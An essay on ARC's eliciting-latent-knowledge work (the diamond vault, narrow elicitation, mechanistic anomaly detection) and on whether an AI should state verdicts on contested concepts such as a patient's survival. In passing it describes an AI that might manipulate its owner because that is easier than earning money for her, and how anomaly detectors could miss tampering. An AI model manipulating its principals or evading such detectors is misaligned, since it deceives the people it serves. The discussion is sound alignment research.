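Mark Xu thought the two problems might be the same. He wanted the AI to answer questions about diamonds no matter how alien the world became, and he did not think this required further reflection on what a diamond is. The right answer is roughly the one a person would give if the sensors were working as intended. He added that a person might still be unable to detect the diamond from any set of observations, since nanobots could be filtering everything she sees.

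Ramana Kumar objected to Xu's view that the answer could be clear even if no observation could ever tell a person whether the diamond is there. He suspected that it depends on what counts as an observation. Observing the world always involves acting on it, even if only by choosing which sensor to read, and the observation that would settle the matter might require disabling the nanobots first, which may be impossible. Christiano replied with imaginary universes simple enough for us to know exactly which feature of the world gives rise to people's beliefs about diamonds. We could say whether that feature is present even if nobody living there could find out.

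Christiano also preferred to ask which properties are ambiguous in a given situation, instead of dividing whole situations into those people understand and those they don't. This approach suits Ruth's case, where it can be unclear whether she survived but clear whether the surgeons did what they promised. He conceded that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but said he was comfortable without one as long as it was easy to find cases in which an algorithm unambiguously fails.

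Charlie Steiner was comfortable with asking an AI about matters that people judge competently, but he worried about the further assumption that people are competent judges of everything that matters until something goes wrong. He argued that if "the same diamond" depends partly on how people define it, treating sameness as a fact "out there in the diamond" will cause trouble, especially if something is searching hard for cases where the definition fails.

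Christiano's answer works for choosing research problems, because a method that can't detect a crude theft isn't worth testing on subtle ones, but it doesn't answer Steiner. Christiano and colleagues mention a thief who swaps the diamond's atoms for other carbon atoms over many years, and they set this case aside as a marginal example of robbery. A system that searches millions of plans for one that nobody will object to is likely to find such marginal examples.

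### Leaving the hard questions to a later self

Xu was content with clear questions because the world may become strange faster than people can work out what to think of it. He wanted the answers to narrow questions to give AI systems an incentive to keep people's immediate surroundings understandable while people think. Christiano and colleagues make the same case at greater length. An AI choosing between plans doesn't need to know whether the people in a bizarre future still count as alive. It can reject every plan that makes this doubtful, provided enough plans remain in which people are clearly alive and well. Those people can then take their time over hard questions, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value, which may need concepts that nobody has yet.

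But the AI has to act now, and what it does now affects the distant future. Christiano and colleagues suggest setting its goals through a chain of delegation. For the owner of the vault, it would work like this:

1. The AI considers many actions, such as locking the door tonight or leaving it unlocked, and predicts where each would lead. Most of these futures contain a version of the owner as she would be tomorrow.
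2. The owner compares these women by asking narrow questions about their last 24 hours. Is the woman on camera what she appears to be? Has she eaten? Has anyone hurt her? The owner doesn't try to work out the long-run consequences.
3. She picks the woman whose decisions she would trust most. By default this is a version of herself, because she trusts people who are similar to her, but she may choose somebody else if she is about to die or thinks that another person would decide more wisely.
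4. That woman makes her own choice from the same set of futures by asking the same sort of questions. She exists only as a prediction, so the AI has to predict whom she would choose.
5. The process repeats many times. Each delegate has had longer to learn than the one before, and the later ones come to have opinions about things that today's owner could not understand.
6. The AI predicts how much the last delegate would like each of the actions it could take tonight, and takes the one she would like best.

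Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict in any detail what the last delegate thinks. Whatever she wants, she will be unhappy if she has lost all power to get it. So the AI can keep the owner safe, acquire money and influence on her behalf, and wait to be told how to use them. The scheme assumes that keeping people safe in the meantime is fairly easy, and that people will accept AI systems that do only the basics until somebody works out what is good.

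Each delegate might choose slightly badly, and the errors could add up over a long chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that everyone already runs this risk, because what we do today affects who we will be tomorrow, and our hope of ending up with good opinions depends on a similar chain. But the comparison leaves out that in ordinary life, nobody searches through thousands of possible tomorrows and brings about the one that scores best.

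### The ten-second advertisement

The owner can check that the woman she will be tomorrow has eaten and that nobody has shot her. But she can't tell whether someone has cleverly talked that woman into a position she would not really endorse, or whether she has caught a virus that will slowly change her values. Christiano and colleagues admit that narrow elicitation will not reveal such things. The AI may call anything people can't model "chance", so it can give the same answer about ordinary noise and about "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". Christiano and colleagues don't even expect it to warn her that her neurons are full of tiny machines if the machines aren't doing much yet.

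In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, after what looks like sensible reflection, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. If the AI takes its goals from her considered opinion, it should now help her make them.

The Alignment Research Center's suggested remedy assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone arranges it. Before the viewer saw the advertisement, she had no strong preference between watching it and watching many other things. In almost all the futures in which she watches something else, she thinks that filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. The AI should therefore discount the one version of her who disagrees with all the others, since she would have trusted each of them equally. It can do this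 even if nobody notices the manipulation or understands how it worked.

For this to work, the AI has to consider both what an adversary could have done and what it could do itself. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether people can get reliable answers to such hypothetical questions. The AI itself could also manipulate the owner, since that might be easier than earning money for her. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose having a person in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI gains nothing by making people easy to please.

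The Alignment Research Center also gives a counterexample to its own rule. Suppose that people stay sane only in air much like today's, and that almost any other mixture slowly drives them mad. If the AI averages over all possible atmospheres, it will report the opinion people hold when mad. The Center would let the AI make an exception for conditions close to those in which humans evolved. This exception would not protect someone who has come across a rare good influence. If one book in a million would have given the owner an excellent reason to change her mind, the AI will still report the opinion of the many versions of her who never opened it.

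Christiano and colleagues' current best guess is that an AI should report the underlying facts. They say the most straightforward alternative is an AI that can tell people when something they wouldn't approve of is influencing their decisions, but they doubt their methods could produce one. If an advertisement shaped a viewer's opinion, an AI that reported underlying facts would have to mention who chose the advertisement and why, because that is part of what caused the opinion.

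### Has the Center changed its mind?

ARC kept the same aim in the year after the report. When it invited proposals in early 2022, it still described the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions. But it changed how it used the test of whether things look normal for the normal reason. In 2021 this test was an informal way to decide whether a proposed method had failed. In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* made the test itself the method. In a comment on the post, Christiano called the approach "quite similar" to the 2021 appendix on narrow elicitation and said it was now the core of ARC's work on ELK.

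The new approach starts from many cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. Researchers try to explain, in terms of the predictor's calculations, why it predicts a steady picture in these cases. When a new plan also leads to a steady picture, they check whether the same explanation covers it, and treat the plan as suspect if it doesn't. The AI no longer has to put anything into words, so people would get only a warning that something unusual lies behind the picture, which is even less of a report than before.

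The method raises an alarm even if a robber leaves a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them. The swap is an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave the arrangement as it was. ARC thinks it plausible to simply define "not stealing the diamond" as any action that leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason. People would then not have to settle whether a perfect copy is the same diamond.

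Some tampering may have slipped into the trusted cases, so ARC would choose a small number ε that is larger than the probability of tampering in those cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the steady pictures could be the complete set of innocent reasons, so the method flags a new picture if even one such set fails to explain it. This produces false alarms. For example, if ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common innocent reasons for a steady picture, the method can't tell any one of them from tampering.

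Kumar doubted that the predictor's reasons would match ours. Its explanation might rely on a concept similar to our idea that objects stay put, one that agrees with ours in every trusted case but differs in a new one. Christiano replied that he could not construct a concrete example and tentatively believed that none was possible, though he was eager to see one. This is hard to judge while ARC has no exact definition of an explanation. Experimental results so far are mixed. Johnston (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested various detectors on language models and found that some discriminated well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

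### People who choose the unusual

The commenter Vaniver pointed out that in the important cases we often want something unusual to happen. If nothing has ever cured a particular cancer, a new drug can't cure it for the normal reason. Christiano answered that the patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that she is healthy, but a new treatment can be what keeps her healthy.

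ARC had raised the same problem about the vault. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, the method may flag a clever defence against a robber just as it would a tampered camera. The suggested solution uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A robber who has taken it must fake each reading. So the AI should trace both readings back to their nearest common cause and check whether that cause is the usual one. ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

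The test suits the cancer patient, because a cured person is healthy in the same sense as someone who never fell ill. It is harder to apply to the woman who came home after a year of having her neurons replaced. She recognises Ruth's sister, tells Ruth's jokes and describes Ruth's wedding. In anyone else, these abilities would come from a living brain that was at the wedding, but hers come from electronic neurons that copied the connections of such a brain. The husband thinks this is like the clever defence, a new way of keeping the same thing safe, while the sister thinks it is like the robber's fake. They can agree on every step of the history and still disagree about which comparison is right, so the test doesn't settle the question.

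Doubt about whether Ruth is alive also doesn't have to mean that something has gone wrong. Her trouble began earlier, with a disease that would probably have killed her by May. An AI that rejected every future in which her survival was doubtful would reject the operation, leaving only futures in which she is almost certainly dead. Cochlear implants are a smaller example from today. A deaf man with an implant turns round when his daughter calls because a device is stimulating his auditory nerve. He hears her for an unusual reason, and the family is delighted. The ordinary-history test makes sense as an alarm against changes that nobody asked for, but it is of little use to people who chose the change and already know that it is unusual.

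The chain of delegation works better here because it depends on trust, not identity. Christiano and colleagues allow a person who is about to die to delegate to someone else, so Ruth could hand her decisions to the woman who will wake up after the operation without first settling whether that woman will be her. But she would still have to decide whether to have the operation, and then whether to trust that woman. To decide, she would want to know how many of her memories and plans are likely to last, whether anyone will feel anything afterwards, and what the surgeons will do with the data. She can't leave these questions to a wiser self ten years from now, because without the operation she probably won't live that long.

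## Why leave the verdict to people?

Suppose an AI has correctly predicted everything the surgeons will do and everything the December patient will remember, and these facts leave open whether Ruth will survive the operation. Telling her beforehand that she will survive would spare her the trouble of deciding, but the AI would have to choose one meaning of "survive" over another. Someone who rules on how many grains make a heap knows that it is a ruling. Ruth, however, would hear "you will survive" in the same tone as "you will sleep for an hour", and could not tell that the AI had decided the first and predicted the second. She has good reason to trust it about the anaesthetic, but knowing more about neurons doesn't make anyone better at choosing which meaning of "survive" should guide her.

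Surgeons also make such choices in their reports without saying so. But each surgeon speaks to a limited number of families, and those families can ask another surgeon who puts it differently. If a single AI system answers for every clinic in the country, its choice may become the meaning of the word before anyone has argued about it.

People may also want to change their minds later. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, nobody had to observe Pluto again to reclassify it, because its size and orbit were already on record. Medical records often lack the facts needed to do this. Doctors used to certify death when the heart and breathing had stopped for good, and many countries now also accept the irreversible loss of all brain function, even while a machine keeps the heart beating. Nobody can apply the newer standard to an old file that gives only a date of death. A clinic that wrote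 only "survived" beside each patient with electronic neurons would create the same problem. This is a reason to keep the facts, but an AI could keep them and still give a verdict.

Ruth has a stronger claim to decide than her relatives or the AI, because the life in question is hers. People already decide in advance whether doctors should keep them alive after severe brain damage, without having to prove that they hold the correct theory of personal identity. If Ruth decides that a woman with her plans and most of her memories is good enough, it is hard to see who could overrule her. But she can't decide what her insurer owes, and after the operation it is unclear who holds her authority. Suppose Ruth said in January that she would regard the operation as her death, and the December patient says that she is Ruth and is glad to be alive. We can't side with the December patient on the ground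 that she is Ruth, since that is the question in dispute. An AI can report both statements and when they were made.

### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more general argument for handing some decisions back to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she asks for machines that can recognise hard choices, where the options can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, as in a choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the architect would make architecture the better choice, and often it doesn't.

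In The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), Chang complains that AI systems always rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. She wants a fourth output, in which the AI leaves the decision to a human. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project to develop such systems.

The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports Chang's reason for leaving a choice between options that are on a par to a person rather than a coin toss. Chang thinks that we shape our own values by committing or drifting, and that machines cannot do this for us. For example, someone choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry can commit to Harry by putting herself behind something about him, and her commitment makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. If she instead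 chooses Harry without committing, she drifts, and he remains on a par with the other two.

Chang's argument doesn't obviously help with "survive". She distinguishes hard choices from cases in which a concept is vague. In vague cases, she says, we may arbitrarily make the concept more precise in one direction or the other, so a machine could decide by tossing a coin. Some philosophers, including John Broome, suspect that her hard choices are themselves cases of vagueness. If "did Ruth survive?" is only a vague question, Chang's argument gives no reason to leave it to people.

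But Ruth's sister would be appalled if the clinic settled the question with a coin toss. She has to decide whether to grieve, and whether to treat the woman who came home as her sister or as a stranger with her sister's memories. There are reasons for each choice, and here Chang's argument does apply. If a form needed filling in, the AI could toss a coin to choose the word, but it shouldn't use the result to tell the sister how to live.

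### What may an expert tell a jury?

American courts have long experience of separating an expert's facts from the verdict. An old common-law rule barred witnesses from stating a conclusion on an "ultimate issue", a question the jury had to resolve to decide the case. Goldstein's *The Psychiatrist's Guide to Right and Wrong* (1989) mentions an early case, from 1840, in which the court would not let a witness say what had caused the backwater in a river. Courts worried that jurors would simply adopt the expert's answer. But judges found it hard to say where helpful testimony ended and forbidden conclusions began, and many courts gave up the rule. In 1975 the Federal Rules of Evidence abolished it for federal trials.

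At John Hinckley's 1982 trial for shooting President Reagan, experts on each side told the jury whether he had been sane, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Two years later Congress added Rule 704(b) to the Federal Rules of Evidence. It bars experts in criminal cases from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state or condition that is part of the definition of the crime or of a defence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Insanity—Scope of Expert Testimony* repeats the Senate's aim of ending the "confusing spectacle" of experts flatly contradicting each other on the question the jury had to answer. Psychiatrists could still testify fully about a defendant's diagnosis, mental state and motives.

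The American Psychiatric Association had asked for a limit of this kind. It argued that a psychiatrist who declares a defendant legally insane makes a "leap in logic" from medical concepts to legal and moral ones, such as free will, on which he has no expertise. This is close to the argument about Ruth's surgeons. Goldstein thought the limit might protect the public image of psychiatry but had no scientific basis. He cites Rudolph Giuliani, then a senior official in the Justice Department, who said that without a conclusion the testimony would be "gobbledy-gook" to a jury. Goldstein also reports a better argument, that lawyers can cross-examine an expert on how he reached a conclusion if he states it, but not if he only hints at it.

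Sometimes the facts leave the jury almost nothing to decide. *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* recounts a discussion of a mother who kills her child believing she is killing the devil. The psychiatrist Seymour Halleck said that an expert who finds that she truly mistook her victim's identity should report it. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether it would then follow that she didn't intend to kill her child.

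In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how close an expert's testimony may come to stating the verdict. In 2020, border officers found 54 pounds of methamphetamine in the door panels and boot of a car that Delilah Diaz was driving into the United States. She said the car was her boyfriend's and she knew nothing about the drugs. She was guilty only if she had carried them knowingly. The trial judge barred a government agent from testifying that all couriers know what they are carrying, but let him say that most do. The jury convicted her.

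The Court held, six to three, that the agent had not broken the rule. An expert who says that everyone in the defendant's position has the guilty state of mind is also saying that she has it. If he says "most", the jurors still have to decide whether she is like the majority. Justice Jackson added that defendants can also use such evidence, for example to explain how people with severe schizophrenia usually understand their own violence. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, noted that the agent could not have said that Diaz "most likely knew". He saw no real difference between that and saying that most people like her know, and asked what the Court would do with an expert who said "99 per cent" instead of "most".

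Gorsuch's objection is even stronger for an AI. Suppose an AI tells Ruth's sister, "Most people who read this record say that the patient survived." The AI has given no verdict of its own, but the sister can only decide whether to go along with the majority. The jurors in Diaz's case could still ask whether she differed from most couriers in what she knew, but the sister can't ask how her case differs, because everyone has read the same record.

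*Diaz* is also a poor precedent because the question it left to the jury had a factual answer. Before her sentencing, Diaz admitted that she had made up the boyfriend and had smuggled drugs before. The insanity cases that inspired the rule are closer to Ruth's. Two psychiatrists may agree on what a man believed and how ill he was but disagree about whether someone that ill is responsible for what he did.

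The rule probably doesn't change what juries do. Fulero and Finkel (1991), in *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony*, gave participants one of ten versions of an insanity case. The pattern of verdicts did not differ according to whether the experts stopped at a diagnosis, went one step short of the final question, or answered it. Some participants seemed to infer the missing conclusion or falsely remember hearing it. Rogers and Ewing (1989), in *Ultimate Opinion Prescriptions*, had already called such bans a cosmetic fix that would obscure more important problems with insanity trials. People who read an AI's facts about Ruth may likewise believe that it told them she survived.

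### Evidence without a recommendation

In most research on AI advice, a system recommends an answer and then explains it, a pattern that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested leaving out the recommendation in a 2022 study of decisions about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions than people without help, but learned nothing. People who saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves also made better decisions, and they did learn. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), Ma, Zheng and colleagues count this as evidence that people think more analytically without a recommendation, but warn that such methods may lead people to neglect good advice.

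The computer scientist Tim Miller turned the idea into a general proposal he named evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. A doctor looking at a child's rash might ask about measles, learn that the spots fit but that the child has had both doses of the vaccine, and then ask about scarlet fever. The system can suggest hypotheses or rule out unlikely ones, but it doesn't need to recommend any.

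*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach, called evaluative AI, with a plain recommendation and with an explanation that names no answer. It looked at the speed and quality of people's decisions, and at whether people followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) or ignored it when it was right (under-reliance). The hope was that evaluative AI would cause less over-reliance than recommendations and less under-reliance than explanations alone. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that people in an earlier test made better decisions without taking longer. Its own experiment, which included a group without any AI help and a group that saw both recommendations and evidence, found no significant improvement. One likely reason is that participants had to ask for the evidence and made little use of it.

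*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar reluctance when people had the AI's verdict as well as the evidence. They agreed with the AI in 50 per cent of the trials in which they reported using the evidence, and in 64 per cent of the others. When they didn't use the evidence, they most often relied on the AI's explanation (59 per cent) or its verdict (48 per cent). This doesn't prove that reading evidence makes people more independent, because those who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to read the evidence.

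A study with 290 participants, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), asked people in Britain to judge whether a theme was present in a text and to pick out the words that showed it. It assigned them at random to no help, a bare recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with the chance to explore other readings, or evidence without a recommendation. Besides accuracy, it measured how well people could tell the two kinds of text apart (their sensitivity) and how ready they were to say "yes" (their criterion). The criterion is

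c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is how often someone says "yes" when the theme is there, F is how often she says "yes" when it isn't, and Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1.

For example, suppose Anna says "yes" to 84 per cent of the texts that contain the theme and 50 per cent of those that don't, while Ben says "yes" to 50 and 16 per cent. If half the texts contain the theme, both are right 67 per cent of the time and have the same sensitivity (d′). But Anna's criterion is −0.5 and Ben's is 0.5, so she leans towards "yes" and he towards "no". An AI could shift people from Ben's habits to Anna's without changing their accuracy. The study's title suggests this kind of effect.

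All these tasks had right answers, or at least answers that the researchers treated as right. The question of whether Ruth survived may not have one, in which case a recommendation can't make people more or less accurate. It can still affect something like the criterion, which is how far people lean towards "yes". An AI that announces "she survived" could move everyone in the same direction, and accuracy scores wouldn't show it. These experiments therefore can't establish that people judge contested concepts better without a recommendation. They do suggest that withholding the recommendation isn't enough if people have to press a button to see the evidence and nobody does.

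Another approach is to let people answer first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's advice, with one in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. The second arrangement did better in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, because people were poor at telling good advice from bad. Ma and colleagues tested a system that discusses its disagreements with the user point by point. On graduate admissions cases chosen to be hard for both people and the AI, it improved people's decisions and their judgement of when to rely on the system. Both methods use the AI's opinion only after the person has formed their own.

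### Are people's verdicts any better?

People's verdicts are inconsistent, while an AI would at least treat like cases alike. Ruth's sister may call the woman in her kitchen an impostor on Monday and ask her for their mother's recipe on Tuesday. Given the same record, one court could order an insurer to pay while another court lets a different insurer off.

If the question has no determinate answer, two people can answer it differently without either being mistaken, so their disagreement alone doesn't show that an AI would do better. But the insurance case is still unfair, which is a reason to settle on one rule. People can choose the rule and let the AI apply it. If a legislature decides that a patient has survived when more than half of her memories remain and nobody has made a second copy, the AI can consistently report whether each of thousands of patients survived under that rule. Anyone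 who dislikes the rule can see who chose it and campaign to change it.

Withholding a verdict can also be evasive. If a wife asks a doctor "Is he dead?" and the monitor readings show that her husband is dead by every standard, the doctor should say yes rather than list the readings. An AI should likewise state the verdict when the facts settle it. Even when they don't, somebody has to act. If nobody decides whether Ruth died, her husband may go on paying for a policy that should have ended, and the delay benefits the insurer. The AI should say which decision needs to be made and who has the authority to make it.

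AI developers have faced a version of this problem in politics and ethics. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, models were to take an objective point of view by default and describe the significant positions fairly, with attention to the evidence for each. The exceptions included violations of fundamental human rights, which models were to plainly call wrong. Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral wording, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If someone asks directly, Claude may decline to give its view while admitting that it has one. It should also avoid false balance and deliberate vagueness.

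This guidance covers questions on which people have already taken sides, but following it in Ruth's case could produce a poor answer. "Some people would say that she survived, and others would not" is balanced, but Ruth's sister already knows that from arguing with her brother-in-law. She also needs to know about the 600 missing episodes and the bleed in March, though people dispute whether an AI can choose such facts without favouring a side. If she has read them and still asks what the AI would say, it can tell her which way it leans and which fact decides it, and add that someone could give that fact less weight without being mistaken about what happened to Ruth.

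## Can the facts be reported without favouring a verdict?

An AI could avoid the word "survived" in every sentence about Ruth and still lead her sister to a verdict. It might do this through its other words, the facts it puts first or leaves out, or a long list of facts that all support the same verdict. It might also state as certain something the evidence only makes likely.

### Words that judge while they describe

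The page about Ruth's year of new neurons did not contain the words "survived" or "harmed", but it did contain "copying errors", which implies that the December patient was supposed to match the January one, and "ordinary forgetting", which implies that nobody need worry about those 300 episodes. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "selfish" with "bad". Calling an act bad tells us almost nothing about what happened, but calling it selfish both criticises it and tells us that the agent put herself ahead of other people.

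An AI could report the description and leave the evaluation to the reader if the two could always be separated. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that they may not be. He was attacking non-cognitivism, the view that value judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. On the account he attacked, a person who uses "selfish" correctly notices a feature that the act has whatever anyone thinks of it, and also disapproves. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that, on this account, someone could master the descriptive part without the evaluation.

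McDowell imagines an outsider who does not share a community's values or even see their point. If the account is right, the outsider should be able to find the feature that members respond to and apply their word to new cases as well as they do. McDowell sees no reason to expect this. People might call it selfish to take the last slice of cake, to refuse to visit a dying uncle, and to visit him for the inheritance. These acts may have nothing in common that the outsider could describe. If so, the concept is "shapeless" in non-evaluative terms.

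McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to question whether agreement about new cases shows that the members share a common feature. A pupil who has learned to add two goes on correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. The earlier numbers do not rule out his way of continuing. We rely on the fact that people with the same training mostly find the same next step natural. If this is true even of arithmetic, agreement about "selfish" is poor evidence of a hidden feature that guides everyone.

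Simon Blackburn replied that a non-cognitivist can accept all this. According to Ramírez Calle's *Between Non-Cognitivism and Realism in Ethics*, Blackburn thinks that thick words project our reactions on to the world. Because people are complicated, a group might well react the same way to a mixed collection of things without being able to say what unites them, except that reaction. Jokes seem to be like this. Nobody can say what all funny jokes have in common without mentioning that they are funny, but anyone can write down a particular joke, even for a reader who won't find it funny.

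The joke example also suggests how an AI could answer McDowell. If his argument works, no general description could replace "selfish" or "harmed". But an AI only has to describe one case at a time, and it can do that without the words themselves. To know which facts matter to people who use those words, it must understand their values, which McDowell's outsider does not, but it need not share them.

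Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that people who think thick concepts are irreducible must also accept a radical holism, on which whether a fact counts for or against something depends on the other facts. The December patient slept through every session, which sounds like a kindness, but it would sound different if the January patient had asked to stay awake on the last day to say goodbye. So if holism is right, an AI that leaves out one fact may change whether the others count for or against something.

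In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) propose two patterns for analysing thick concepts using only a thin concept, such as "good", and a description. In the first, a thick word specifies only the general type of feature that makes something good. To call a distribution of wealth just is to say that it is good, and that it has some unspecified features that make any distribution with them good. The outsider gets stuck because he cannot pick out the just distributions until he knows which features make a distribution good. In the second pattern, the description itself contains a further evaluation. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts a risk of harm for the sake of something good enough to outweigh it. An AI that wanted to avoid praising Ruth's courage would have to say what she risked and what she hoped to gain, because writing that she took a risk for something worthwhile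 would still evaluate her goal.

Measurements can also depend on evaluations. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim mixed if the definition of at least one of its variables depends on a value judgement. "Long commutes lower well-being" is a mixed claim, because a researcher has to decide what counts as well-being before measuring it. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, on The Brains Blog, Alexandrova points out that even scientists who only want to find generalisations must choose which of people's subjective evaluations matter. For example, a commuter may be miserable every morning and still say that he is satisfied with his life.

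In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova argues that science should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them. She wants researchers to make the value judgements in their measures explicit, check whether people who disagree about values would accept them, and consult those affected if they would not. Another suggestion is to turn a mixed claim into a conditional, such as "if well-being is satisfaction with one's life, commuting lowers it". An AI that gave conditional verdicts about Ruth would be doing the same thing.

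Alexandrova's check applies to the claim that the December patient can describe 1,400 of 2,000 episodes. Counting episodes assumes that memories matter and that each matters equally. Suppose the 2,000 episodes belong to 100 chapters of Ruth's life, such as her first job or her father's illness, and the December patient can describe something from 98 of them. The patient can then describe 70 per cent of the episodes but something from 98 per cent of the chapters. Neither unit is neutral, but the AI can find out whether the choice between them would change the sister's verdict. If it would, she should see both figures; otherwise one is enough.

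### How sure is sure enough?

The page about Ruth gave a percentage for each claim. Suppose the AI had left these out and written "The December patient feels the cold" when it was 80 per cent confident. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can make such a statement on the evidence alone. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

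This can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that the December patient feels the cold, *a* the cost of saying that she does if she doesn't, and *b* the cost of saying that she doesn't if she does. The expected cost of "she does" is (1 − *p*)*a*, and the expected cost of "she doesn't" is *pb*. So it is better to say that she does when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If treating a feeling woman as a machine is nine times as bad as treating a machine as a feeling woman, the AI should say that she feels the cold whenever it is more than 10 per cent confident that she does. An AI that is 80 per cent confident should therefore say so. A relative who fears that the family will give its love and savings to something that feels nothing might think the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first. The threshold would then be 90 per cent, and the same AI, with the same evidence, should say that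 she doesn't feel the cold.

Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities, rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. A scientist who tests a vaccine cannot choose one threshold of evidence for everybody, because some users will give it to children and others to animals, and a mistake would be more serious for some than for others. An AI is in the same position, because the sister, the insurer and the clinic may all read its report.

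Rudner had foreseen this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80 per cent, and must have judged the evidence for it to be strong enough. One can object that being 80 per cent confident is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. But Steele's 2012 paper *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* offers another argument for Rudner's conclusion, which is that scientists often have to communicate on a coarse scale that does not match what they believe. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "about as likely as not" for 33 to 66 per cent. If the evidence supports something between 60 and 75 per cent, the scientist has to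 choose a phrase, and it is reasonable to consider which mistake would be worse.

Gregor Betz defended value-free science in 2013 by arguing that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, and then have no serious risk of error to weigh. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* sorts the hedges he describes into several types, including adding a qualification or condition to the claim and giving more than one interpretation of ambiguous data. The AI could be much more confident in writing "if feeling depends only on the signals that neurons exchange, she feels the cold" than "she probably feels the cold". Betz took the IPCC as his model, but *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to translate its claims. The insurer must eventually put the patient on one list or another, and whoever does that from the hedged sentence must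 decide which mistake to risk.

Hedging can also go too far. The AI could be almost certain that the December patient remembers between one and 2,000 episodes, but that range is too wide to help the sister. How much precision to give up for safety again depends on what readers need.

*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* offers a different defence, which suits Ruth's case better because it does not require removing every value judgement. It argues that people can use a scientific claim to justify a public decision only if the claim rests on standards of evaluation they share, so scientists should hedge when the unhedged claim would rest on standards that are not widely shared. "She survived" rests on such a standard, and so does "she feels the cold" if the AI has to adopt a disputed theory of consciousness to say it.

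An AI can avoid much of Steele's problem by printing the range "60 to 75 per cent", since it doesn't need a fixed set of phrases. But it still has to decide which possibilities to mention, and Rudner's argument applies to that decision too. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the patient was in pain during the bleed. If the AI mentions every possibility with a 1 per cent chance, the report will be far too long, and if it mentions none of them, it may leave out the one the sister would care about most.

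Readers also need to know how reliable the percentages are. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* explains that no single event can refute a probability between 0 and 100 per cent, but a set of events can. Things that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time. Over thousands of operations, the clinic could check the AI's estimates of what patients remember in this way, but not its estimates of what they feel, because nobody ever learns the answer. Both kinds of estimate look alike, so the AI should mark which ones have been checked against outcomes.

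### The same experiment told twice

Bernard Williams showed how much the way a story is told can affect a verdict on survival. *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) begins with two men, A and B, who enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. The person who comes out with A's body seems to remember B's life and has B's character, and vice versa. Williams calls these two the A-body-person and the B-body-person, names that leave open who they are.

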